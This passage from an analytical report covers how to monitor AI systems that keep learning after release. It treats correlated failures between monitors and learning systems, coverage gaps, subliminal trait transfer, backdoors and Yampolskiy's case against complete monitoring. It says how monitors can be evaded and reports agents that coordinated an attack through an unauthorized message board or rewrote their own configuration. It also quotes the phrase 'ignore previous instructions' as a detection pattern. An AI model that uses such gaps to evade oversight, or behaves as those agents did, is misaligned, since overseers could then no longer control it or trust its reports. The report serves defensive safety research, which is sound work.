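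The project instead kept a therapist in charge. The robot chose most of its actions, but the therapist could override any of them before the robot carried it out. She is separate from the robot in nearly every way, including her inputs. DREAM notes that speech recognition worked poorly for young children. A software monitor reading the robot's transcript of a child's words would have inherited every mistake in it, even if the monitor reasoned very differently from the robot. The therapist hears the child directly, but she judges the robot's actions and can't see what it has learned.

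Speech and emotion recognition have improved since 2019, so a software monitor may now be more feasible. Ghanem argues that a human reviewer who sees a machine's verdict before forming her own view is no longer independent of it, and recommends designs in which she has to judge first.

### The probability that both fail

Suppose an assessor has a large collection of harmful lessons and presents each one to the learning system and, separately, to the monitor. The learning system errs if it accepts the lesson, which happens with probability a. The monitor errs if it passes the lesson, and the probability of that is its miss rate, m. A harmful lesson enters the store unhindered only if both err:

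P(both fail) = am + r√(a(1 − a)m(1 − m))

Here r is the correlation between the two failures. It is zero if they are statistically independent, which means that the monitor is equally likely to miss a lesson whether or not the learning system has accepted it. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If 1 stands for a failure and 0 for a success, the two variables have means a and m and standard deviations √(a(1 − a)) and √(m(1 − m)). Their covariance is P(both fail) − am, and r is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations.

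Let a and m both be 0.1. With r = 0:

P(both fail) = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

With r = 0.5:

P(both fail) = 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055

Out of 1,000 harmful lessons, the learning system accepts 100. The independent monitor stops 90 of those and the correlated one stops 45, although both miss 10 per cent of the full 1,000. A developer who publishes only the miss rate leaves out what a buyer most needs to know, which is the share of accepted harmful lessons that the monitor stops.

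A small r can still be bad news, because r can reach 1 only when a and m are equal. If a is 0.1 and m is 0.01, the highest possible value is about 0.3, and at that value every lesson the monitor misses is one the learning system has also accepted. Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio is easier to interpret:

ratio = P(both fail) ÷ am

The ratio also equals the monitor's miss rate on harmful lessons the learning system has accepted, divided by its miss rate on all harmful lessons. It is 1 when failures are independent and 5.5 in the example with r = 0.5.

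Failures can be correlated even if the two systems have nothing in common, because some lessons are hard for any system. Ghanem takes this from a model by Eckhardt and Lee. Suppose half of the harmful lessons are obvious and neither system ever gets them wrong. The other half are subtle, and each system fails on 20 per cent of those, independently of the other. Each then fails on 10 per cent of all harmful lessons, but both fail on half of 0.2 × 0.2, or 2 per cent, which is twice the product of their rates. Littlewood and Miller showed that the correlation r can also be negative. This happens if the learning system fails only on one half of the lessons and the monitor only on the other, so that they never fail together. A designer who knows where the learning system is weak could try to make the monitor strong there.

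### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced the question of independence long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without contact with each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them produce. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

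Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an approaching object. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared each program's 241 results per case with those of a well-tested reference program.

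Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99 per cent of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases, a figure that follows from the test statistic Knight and Leveson report. Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

In one pair of programs with such overlap, the program from Virginia failed in 323 cases and the one from Irvine in 936. Independent failures at these rates would coincide less than once in a million cases, but the Irvine program failed in all 323 cases where the Virginia program did. The correlation is about 0.59, the highest that these two failure rates allow. As a monitor of the Virginia program, the Irvine program would have had the wrong answer every time the Virginia program failed, even though it was right in 99.9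 per cent of cases overall.

Some of the faults were misunderstandings of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer thought of only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson concluded that the shared faults they examined came from the difficulty of the problem, not from flaws in the specification. They cautioned that their result held for one small problem and did not show that N-version programming is useless. Some advocates of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it.

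Forty years later Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, which ran on 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million cases, two or more of those 48 failed together 429 times, against 115 expected if failures were independent. The shared failures extended across agents and languages. Redundancy still helped a good deal. On average, a single program failed in 387 cases and a majority vote among three failed in 131, and 68 per cent of possible trios never failed.

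Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to passages of the specification that are hard or ambiguous, a different diagnosis from Knight and Leveson's for the same document. The cause matters for monitors because if two systems fail together from reading the same vague definition of harm, a second definition may stop them from doing so, but it probably won't if the lessons themselves are hard to judge. Someone else also has to write the second definition. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment in which one person wrote three specifications, each in a different specification language, and call their independence "syntactic only".

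*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares the benefit of a majority vote among programs with the benefit expected if the programs failed independently. Ghanem reports that, for programs written by twelve models on 224 problems, voting among five programs delivered less than half of the expected benefit.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

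A monitor that reads notes or training text will usually be a language model, and so will many of the learning systems it watches. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions mostly had ten options, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

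Models from the same company agreed more, by 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. More accurate models also agreed more, whoever had made them. On the smaller leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with 5 to 6 more points of agreement, over twice the effect of a shared company. Company names are therefore a weak guide to independence. For example, one model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

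In another test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences correlated at about 0.65. That is the closest of their figures to r, but it is probably too high, because any quirk in a human rating affects both models' differences.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated less accurate models, especially those related to the grader, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. A monitor that shares a false belief with the learning system will likewise approve a note that states it.

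Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity for this problem, called CAPA:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

c_obs is the observed probability that two models give the same answer. The software calculates it from the probabilities that the models assign to each option, so it also depends on their confidence. c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would both be right on 64 per cent and would share a wrong answer on another 1.3 per cent, so c_exp is 0.653. If the two models agree on 75 per cent, CAPA is 0.28. A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 is the maximum.

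Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-form answers of 39 other models to difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. After the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for all nine judges. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 per cent of a more capable Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

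They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. If that continues, the most accurate monitors will tend to make the same mistakes as the systems they check.

For yes-or-no verdicts by two systems with equal error rates, CAPA equals r in the formula for joint failure. The published values don't apply directly to monitors, though, because they come from multiple-choice questions, where part of the similarity lies in choosing the same wrong answer. A monitor that has to call a lesson harmful or harmless can be wrong in only one way, so the similarity depends on whether both systems err on the same lessons. Goel and colleagues also tested knowledge and reasoning, not judgements of harm, and say that their results on oversight show a correlation but don't establish its cause.

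Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If fifteen models were each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

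At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, which suggests letting any member of a panel of monitors block an item. That would lower the miss rate but raise the false alarm rate. If fifteen monitors each flag a different 1 per cent of the harmless items, the panel blocks 15 per cent of them. The panel would raise fewer false alarms if its monitors wrongly flagged the same items.

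### A monitor unlike the system it watches

These are reasons to choose a monitor as different from the learning system as possible, but a very different monitor may not understand what it reads. Suppose the office assistant writes itself the note "HP ok → new acct". The assistant will read this as permission to pay Harlow Plumbing's new account, and another copy of the same model probably will too, but an unrelated model might think HP means the computer maker. The difficulty is greater for network weights, because a monitor that uses a probe or a persona vector depends on the learning system for its readings.

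The formula for joint failure can be used to compare a closely related monitor with an unrelated one that understands less. With a = 0.1, a related monitor with m = 0.1 and r = 0.5 leaves a joint failure rate of 0.055. An unrelated monitor with r = 0 and three times the miss rate leaves only 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. It would have to miss 55 per cent of harmful lessons to do as badly as the related one. On these invented numbers, an independent monitor can be much less accurate than a related one and still leave fewer joint failures, though a monitor that understands little would probably also raise more false alarms.

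A more capable monitor may reduce joint failures less than its lower miss rate suggests. Suppose an upgrade halves the miss rate m from 0.2 to 0.1, but the new model is more similar to the learning system, so the correlation r between their errors rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The joint failure rate then rises slightly, from 0.044 to 0.046. Whether r rises that steeply in practice is unknown.

Goel and colleagues provide some evidence that a less capable supervisor can be useful because it is different. They trained larger models on the answers of smaller models that had specialized in a task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two had differed more at the start, and on average they became more accurate than their supervisors. Part of the gain came from knowledge that only the smaller model had. These experiments involved training rather than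 monitoring, and how far a monitor can lag behind the learning system in ability is a separate question.

One practical compromise is to use two monitors. A monitor related to the learning system reads the store and reports how the system will interpret each item, while a fixed program checks the few most important facts, such as account numbers, against outside records. The fixed program doesn't need to understand the assistant's shorthand if it checks the number itself.

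### Estimating the correlation

An assessor could estimate r as follows:

1. Collect harmful lessons of many kinds, about which people have already agreed that they are harmful.
2. Present each lesson to the learning system with the monitor switched off, and record whether the system accepts it.
3. Present the same lessons to the monitor, including those the learning system refused, and record which it passes.
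4. Count how often both failed, only one did, or neither did.

Suppose that out of 1,000 lessons, the learning system and the monitor both fail on 40, the learning system alone fails on 60, the monitor alone fails on another 60, and neither fails on 840. Then a and m are both 0.1, P(both fail) is 0.04, and r = (0.04 − 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.33. The monitor misses 10 per cent of all lessons but 40 per cent of those the learning system accepts. The second step needs a copy of the learning system that the assessor can discard afterwards, since it will have retained some of the lessons.

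Records from ordinary use can't replace this test, because an operator can count the harmful items the monitor caught, but nobody notices when both systems fail until the damage appears.

When failures are common, a test with 1,000 lessons is enough to distinguish a correlation of 0 from one of 0.5. With a and m at 0.1, the assessor would expect 10 joint failures if r is 0 and 55 if it is 0.5. If both rates are 0.001, the probability of a joint failure is one in a million when r is 0 and about one in 2,000 when r is 0.5. Joint failures are then about 500 times as likely with the higher correlation, but the assessor will most likely see none in 1,000 lessons in either case. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the joint failure rate is no higher than one in a million would take about three million harmful lessons without a joint failure. Knight and Leveson could run a million cases because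 a computer generated them and a reference program supplied the answers, whereas people have to supply the judgements for harmful lessons.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about software on which lives depend in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that, at the very low failure rates such software requires, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently, and that the informal arguments for this assumption are too weak to justify it either.

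Testing only on difficult lessons, where both systems fail more often, can hide the correlation. In the example with obvious and subtle lessons, the two systems fail independently within the subtle half, so a test on subtle lessons alone would give r = 0. Over all the lessons, r is 0.11 and joint failures are twice as common as independence would predict. To correct for this, the assessor would have to know how common each kind of lesson is in real use. An attacker could make even that correction wrong by choosing lessons on which both systems fail.

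The estimate also goes out of date. Ghanem recommends measuring again whenever a developer updates a model, and a learning system changes with every lesson. If the system has access to which items the monitor rejects, it may learn to produce items that pass. A growing share of its errors will then be ones the monitor misses, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

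## How much the monitor covers

Miss rates and correlations describe only the items a monitor examines. A harmful item that it never examines gets through, however accurate or independent the monitor is. Coverage has three axes:

- which parts of the knowledge store the monitor reads
- which kinds of harm it looks for
- how often it looks

High coverage on one axis does not imply high coverage on the other two. Suppose the office assistant has 10,000 notes, and a monitor checks them all each night for commands that erase files. It covers the whole store but only one kind of harm, so it misses the fraudster's note about Harlow Plumbing. The bookkeeper's look-up program runs before every payment but reads only account numbers.

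Let s be the share of harmful items that lie where the monitor reads, h the share whose harm is of a kind it looks for, and t the share it reads before the system first uses them. The share c that meets all three conditions lies between these limits:

s + h + t − 2 ≤ c ≤ the smallest of s, h and t

If s, h and t are all 90 per cent, c is between 70 and 90 per cent. If s and h are 100 per cent and t is 10 per cent, c is 10 per cent.

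Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, distinguishes slow monitoring, at intervals, from live monitoring, in real time. The difference is large if the system uses new items soon. Suppose it uses each new item once a day on average, at random times, and the monitor reads the store every T days. Then:

share used before the monitor reads it = 1 − (1 − e⁻ᵀ)/T

This is 86 per cent for weekly reading, 37 per cent for nightly reading and 2 per cent for hourly reading.

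An operator can count the notes a monitor reads and log when it reads them, but nobody can count all the possible harms. A claim that a monitor checks for 95 per cent of harms can therefore only mean 95 per cent of those on a list that somebody wrote.

### Combinations

Reading each note on its own does not cover harm that depends on several notes together, as with the house key and the holiday. A store of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. For 10,000 items, that is 49,995,000 pairs and about 167 billion triples. At a thousand checks a second, checking every pair takes about 14 hours, and checking every triple takes more than five years.

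Checking only the combinations that a new note creates takes less time. One more note forms 10,000 new pairs, which take ten seconds to check, but also 49,995,000 new triples, which take 14 hours. A monitor that checks triples could not keep up with an assistant that writes even two notes a day.

Checking at retrieval avoids most of this work. If the assistant retrieves ten notes for a request, they form 45 pairs and 120 triples. At 50 requests a day, the monitor would check less than 2 per cent of all pairs in a year, but they would be the pairs the assistant retrieved together.

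This leaves out combinations spread over several requests. A caller can ask about the key on Monday and the holiday on Tuesday, and neither retrieval contains both notes. The monitor could record what it has released to each caller, but two callers can share what they learn. The monitor also doesn't cover whatever the agent combines between requests, for example when it condenses its notes overnight.

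Sheth and colleagues recommend a hierarchy in which monitors that use little compute screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable monitors. A fast program might select one pair in a thousand, leaving about 50,000 for a language model to read. Coverage then depends on how the program selects pairs. If it looks for shared words, it will probably skip the two household notes, which have only "the" and "is" in common.

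### Knowledge outside the watched store

A system may keep what it learns somewhere the monitor doesn't read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unauthorized shared message board to coordinate an attack on the company Hugging Face. A monitor that reads only each agent's own memory can miss such messages.

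Sheth and colleagues relay a report that an agent running on OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and that nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. A monitor of the agent's notes might have missed the instructions, because people usually treat a configuration file as part of the program.

Yampolskiy connects this problem to the extended mind hypothesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. On their view, an object outside the body can be part of a person's mind if it does the same job as part of the brain. If an AI system uses databases, networks and other AI systems in this way, it is unclear where the system ends and what the monitor should read.

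A practical definition of the store, for a monitor, would be every place the system can write to and later read from. The operator could then block writing to any place the monitor can't read. This works for a robot that only folds towels, but an office assistant needs email and can store a note by emailing itself.

### Lessons with no visible content

A monitor can also read the right material and find nothing, because the harm isn't visible in it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described such a case in 2025 under the name subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, explain the design:

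1. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls and ask it to continue short lists of numbers.
2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They train a second model, the student, on the rest. It starts from the same base model but never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that in the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, the student chose owls more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for students of a neutral teacher. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student, and the article's title quotes one student's advice to a user who was fed up with their husband. MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026) adds that harmful tendencies still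 passed on after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that code and written reasoning carried traits too.

The network with two weights, whose answer is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows how this can happen. The teacher and student both start with the weights (1, 1). The teacher then acquires a trait that changes its weights to (2, 1), so its answer to the input (1, 0) rises from 1 to 2. That answer stands for the love of owls. The student trains only on the input (1, 1), to which the teacher answers 3 and the student answers 2. A training step that removes this error raises each of the student's weights by 0.5, to (1.5, 1.5). The student's answer to (1, 0) is now 1.5, halfway to the teacher's, even though it never trained on that input.

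A student that starts at (0, 4) answers 4 to (1, 1), and the same kind of correction moves it to (−0.5, 3.5). Its answer to (1, 0) falls from 0 to −0.5, further from the teacher's answer of 2.

In general, let Δ be the teacher's change from the shared starting weights, and let J describe how the outputs on the training inputs vary with the weights. If Δ is small and the student learns to match the teacher's outputs, its first step is about ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. Then:

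Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the training inputs are about. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes Cloud and colleagues' theory in similar terms. The theory, together with the failure to find transfer between independently initialized models, suggested that teacher and student must be related.

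That condition now looks like a matter of degree. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer through numbers from an OLMo model to a Qwen model, but Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between unrelated models. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points.

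A household robot that trains on its own conversations, or on those of other robots of the same model, fully meets the original condition. The way it trains matters too. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favoured cats. A student whose weights could all change freely named cats 3 per cent of the time, and one trained through the smallest possible adapter did so 87 per cent of the time. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had argued that the effect depends on such adapters, but Tang and colleagues observed it without them. Feng and colleagues also strengthened it with penalties on large changes or with more distinct examples. Keeping each month's lessons in a separate adapter would make a hidden trait easier to remove, but perhaps also easier to acquire.

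A monitor may be able to detect some traces by looking for unusual number frequencies, but it would need to know the normal ones. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer remained in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. Testing the student afterwards can also fail. Feng and colleagues report that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in replies to everyday requests.

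Tracking provenance is probably the better defence. If each training text carries a record of the model that wrote it, the monitor can reject everything from a model later found to be harmful. Cloud and colleagues also suggest that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and data come from. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, which followed seven traits through repeated rounds of training, offers some reassurance. The traits usually faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew, the model's writing got worse.

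### Learning that nobody foresaw

A monitor looks for the harms that somebody thought of, while a learning system may acquire knowledge of a kind nobody expected. Sheth and colleagues study the extreme case, an open-ended system, which keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable to an observer. Let E(t, u) be the average error an observer makes when it uses only what it knew at time t to predict what the system produces at a later time u. Then:

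- Novelty: for every u after t, there is a later v with E(t, v) > E(t, u).
- Learnability: for any t < u < v, E(u, v) < E(t, v).

By this definition, a monitor that stops learning at release will always encounter something harder to predict than what came before, but one that keeps learning will predict better. For the same reason, a safety certificate that was valid when issued may not be valid a few months later.

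A monitor can still judge something it couldn't predict, just as a teacher can mark an essay without knowing in advance what the pupil will write. Novelty prevents a monitor from working only if it makes the item hard to judge, as it might with a new chemical compound.

Sheth and colleagues propose overseers that develop alongside the system, learn to assess new kinds of product and adjust their thresholds. They also suggest a budget that limits how much successive products may differ. A robot's owner could similarly let it keep only as many new skills each week as the monitor can examine. Such limits sacrifice some of the benefit of learning, and Sheth and colleagues argue that safety, speed and novelty can't all be maximized at once.

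Ordinary continual learning causes a related problem, because it takes away the developer's last word. A developer can filter the training data, train the model to behave well, test it and then freeze it. If the model learns after release, its lessons come after all these safeguards and can undo them:

- Someone can teach the model a subject that the developer filtered out, a little in each conversation. A filter that reads the conversations separately may pass them all.
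- Testers can give a fresh copy invented memories before release, but it is hard to imitate months of real ones, in which one event led to another.
- Nobody selects an agent's working environment for its effect on character, so incentives like those that taught an agent to hand out refunds can go unnoticed.
- A doubtful conclusion about its own goals used to disappear when the conversation ended. An agent with a memory can keep it, and pass it on if several agents share the memory.

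How serious this is depends on the design. The old tests remain partly informative if lessons stay as readable text and the developer limits how far the system can drift from the version it tested, but they become less informative every month if lessons go into the weights without any limit. A developer can also hold back each weight update until the monitor has approved the source conversation. This keeps rejected lessons out of the weights, but it protects only against harms the monitor can recognize in a conversation.

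### Testing for life

A monitor can't find every harmful item by reading, but it can also test what the system does. *Lifelong Testing of Smart Autonomous Systems* (Abbass, Harvey and Yaxley, 2018) proposes watchdog agents that keep testing a learning system for as long as it runs. The idea comes from animal testing, in which a researcher exposes an animal to standard situations and classifies its reactions.

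A watchdog monitors the system's surroundings, assesses the risk of the system's actions and can block them. It also generates hypothetical situations to test how the system would respond. During a test, the system's response goes to the watchdog instead of the motors, so the watchdog can check whether a car would run a red light without the car moving.

The car must always obey hard rules, such as a legal speed limit, but may break soft ones, such as a comfortable turning rate, in an emergency. After each round of learning, the monitor has to identify which violations are new, which have stopped, and which good behaviour the system has gained or lost.

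Checking a given action against the rules is fairly easy, but finding a situation that would make the system break a rule is much harder. Abbass and colleagues say that no procedure can always solve this second problem. They therefore want many watchdogs to divide up the search under the direction of a "shepherd" agent.

Repeated testing does accumulate coverage. Suppose a harmful lesson shows itself in one situation out of 100,000, and the watchdogs try 10,000 random situations every night. Then:

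chance of finding it in k nights = 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^(10,000k)

This is about 10 per cent after one night and 95 per cent after thirty. The calculation assumes that the system retains the lesson and doesn't recognize the tests.

The watchdogs treat the system as a black box, so in principle they can detect the effects of knowledge stored in weights, in an unwatched file or in innocent-looking numbers. For the same reason, they can't identify which item the operator should delete. Abbass and colleagues concede that individually harmless actions can cause harm together, and that checking combinations of actions could overwhelm the watchdogs. They present a design but no experiment testing it.

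### Looking for hazards systematically

A wider search still needs a list of harms to search for. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of drawing up such a list that engineers have used for decades in industries where failures can kill. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply its ideas to AI. It has four steps, shown here for the office assistant:

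1. Name the losses and the states that can lead to them. The loss is money paid to a fraudster, and the dangerous state is an unverified account number that the assistant could use.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who can act on what and what information comes back. Here it includes the emails, the assistant, its notes, the monitor, the payment software and the bookkeeper.
3. For each control action, ask how it could be unsafe.
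4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action.

The third step gives four ways the action "quarantine a note" can go wrong. The monitor may fail to quarantine a false note, quarantine a true one, act after the payment has gone out, or release the note too early or too late. Someone who thinks only about misses and false alarms could overlook the last two, which are errors of timing.

STPA also finds accidents in which every part works as intended. For example, the monitor may correctly quarantine Harlow's new number while the payment software, as designed, falls back on the last number it used, which belongs to an account the plumbers have closed.

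Barrett and colleagues cite evidence that STPA has identified hazards other methods missed, mostly in systems without AI but also in one application to AI. They say no method of hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list. Their work covers neither interactions among several AI agents nor systems that modify their own training or architecture. An operator would have to repeat the analysis when the assistant learns to do something that changes the control structure, such as opening an account.

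### The argument that advanced AI cannot be monitored

Yampolskiy argues that no method will close all the gaps. His case can be set out as follows:

1. To monitor a system is to predict its advanced capabilities accurately, for any input, in time to prevent harm.
2. Advanced systems acquire capabilities that nobody built in or thought to test for.
3. Their behaviour may be computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run every step.
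4. A system that notices the monitor may hide what it can do until it is too late to intervene.
5. Somebody can plant a backdoor, a secret trigger, that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the network's code.
6. Therefore no monitor, human or machine, can reliably foresee every dangerous capability of an advanced system.

What a monitor can detect depends largely on how monitoring is defined. A monitor of stored knowledge has to find a lesson after the robot has learned it and before the robot uses it. Yampolskiy says that emergent properties cannot, by definition, be detected in advance, but this monitor doesn't have to foresee what the robot will learn. It does have to predict what the robot could do with the lesson.

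Unexpected capabilities are a problem for any monitor that checks a fixed list. Some researchers reply that smaller models usually show early forms of such capabilities. Yampolskiy seems right to answer that this doesn't help with capabilities nobody tests for.

Irreducibility is less convincing as an obstacle. Yampolskiy takes the idea from Stephen Wolfram and does not prove that it applies to any particular AI system. Even if the only way to predict a system's full behaviour is to simulate it, some facts about it are easier to establish. If the payment software blocks sums above £500, nobody needs to simulate the assistant to know that it can't pay £600 at once.

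Tests of behaviour are the most vulnerable to concealment. Yampolskiy cites Volkswagen, which programmed engines to reduce their emissions only during tests. An inspector who could read the engine's program would have had a better chance of catching this than one who measured the exhaust. A monitor with access to the knowledge store has a similar advantage, at least where the store is readable.

The backdoor result by Goldwasser and colleagues is the firmest part of the case because it is a mathematical proof. It means that a monitor can't certify a network from an untrusted source by inspecting it. Supervising the training may not be enough either, since the attacker may need to control only the random numbers used in training. But the proof concerns someone who plants a trigger on purpose and keeps the key to it, so we can conclude little from it about harmful lessons that a robot learns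 by accident.

Yampolskiy also cites van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, who showed that no observer can always tell from a robot's program whether the robot will always obey a given set of rules. So no monitor can give a correct answer in every case. A monitor could still sometimes answer "undecided" and quarantine the item, though a cautious one might quarantine a great deal.

So the argument holds against complete monitoring but doesn't settle how much a partial monitor can achieve. If a monitor examines 60 per cent of harmful items and misses 10 per cent of those, it stops 54 per cent of the total. That is useful against accidents, which aren't directed at the gaps in coverage. But an attacker who knows what goes unexamined will put every harmful item there, and the monitor will then stop almost nothing. The operator can limit the damage by tying the assistant's permissions to coverage, so that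 the assistant may use unexamined notes to answer questions but not to make payments.

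## How reliable the monitor is

A monitor can misjudge the items it does examine, and how much its errors matter depends on how many of those items are harmful. Suppose a company runs one monitor over the stores of many office assistants. The stores hold a million items, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor has a miss rate of 5 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent:

- Of the 100 harmful items, it catches 95 and misses 5.
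- Of the 999,900 harmless items, it flags 9,999.

The monitor raises 10,094 flags, of which 95 are right, or fewer than 1 in 100. It judges 99 per cent of all items correctly, but this figure does not measure its quality, because a monitor that never flagged anything would judge 99.99 per cent correctly.

In general, if p is the share of items that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate:

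share of flags that are right = p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f)

Reducing m to zero would hardly help, since still only about 1 flag in 100 would be right. For half of the flags to be right, f would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

If a person spends a minute on each flag, the review takes 168 hours, or about four working weeks. A second, slower check could remove most of the flags before a person reviews them. If it had the same error rates and its errors were unrelated to the first check's, about 100 harmless and 90 harmful items would remain flagged, so nearly half of the flags would be right. The number of missed harmful items would rise from 5 to about 10.

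NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a real arrangement of this kind, which OpenAI published in October 2026. It screens what agents do rather than what they have stored. Probes first check a model's activations, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms at this stage to miss fewer problems. A language model reviews what the probes flag, and an investigating agent examines whatever still looks suspicious. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes did not flag.

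A random sample of the items the monitor passed can expose a first stage that misses a lot, but it is a poor way to find rare misses. In the example of a million items, a 5 per cent sample of the passed items contains about 49,500 items and has a 23 per cent chance of including even one of the five missed items.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose this monitor flags items by score. The scores of harmless items form a bell curve around 0, those of harmful items form one around 3.97, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives the error rates used above. Other thresholds give these results for the same million items:

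| Threshold | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 1 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 2.33 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 3.09 | 19 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 3.72 | 40 | 100 | 37% |

The monitor is equally good in every row. Only a better monitor, whose two curves lie further apart, could reduce both errors at once.

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. If a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms, 2.33 is the cheapest of the four. If it costs as much as 100, the cheapest is 3.09. For a single item that is harmful with probability q, the operator should have the monitor flag it if

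q × cost of a miss > (1 − q) × cost of a false alarm

One monitor can therefore use several thresholds. It might stop an assistant from making payments when a note is slightly suspicious, which does little harm if the note is genuine, but delete a note only when the note is almost certainly fake.

Real scores may not form two neat curves, as the trust-scoring monitor for hospital records showed.

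### What monitoring costs when nothing is wrong

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured what four defences of an agent's memory cost when nobody is attacking it:

- Sanitization compares each turn of a conversation with eight patterns typical of attacks, such as "ignore previous instructions", and blocks any match.
- Provenance checking blocks turns that didn't come from the user.
- Anomaly detection asks a language model whether each turn is suspicious, and blocks it if the answer is yes.
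- A reranker works at retrieval. It asks a language model whether to trust each memory the agent has retrieved, and withholds those it distrusts. The language model sees neither the user's question nor the conversation the memory came from.

The agent read the first 150 turns of five long conversations from LoCoMo, a public collection of dialogues with questions about them. It stored memories as it read and then answered 255 questions. Of these, 55 had no answer in the conversations, and the agent was supposed to say so. Bhowmik ran every arrangement three times. The same small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, served as the agent and as the judge in the last two defences. Nobody had planted anything in the conversations, so he counted every alarm as false. The accuracy figures below are for the 200 questions that had answers.

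| Defence | False alarms | Change in accuracy (points) | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitization | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.7 | 0% |
| Provenance checking | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.8 | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | 9 of 2,250 turns | +4.7 | 1.5% |
| Reranker | 169 of 7,650 memories | +0.6 | 3.0% |
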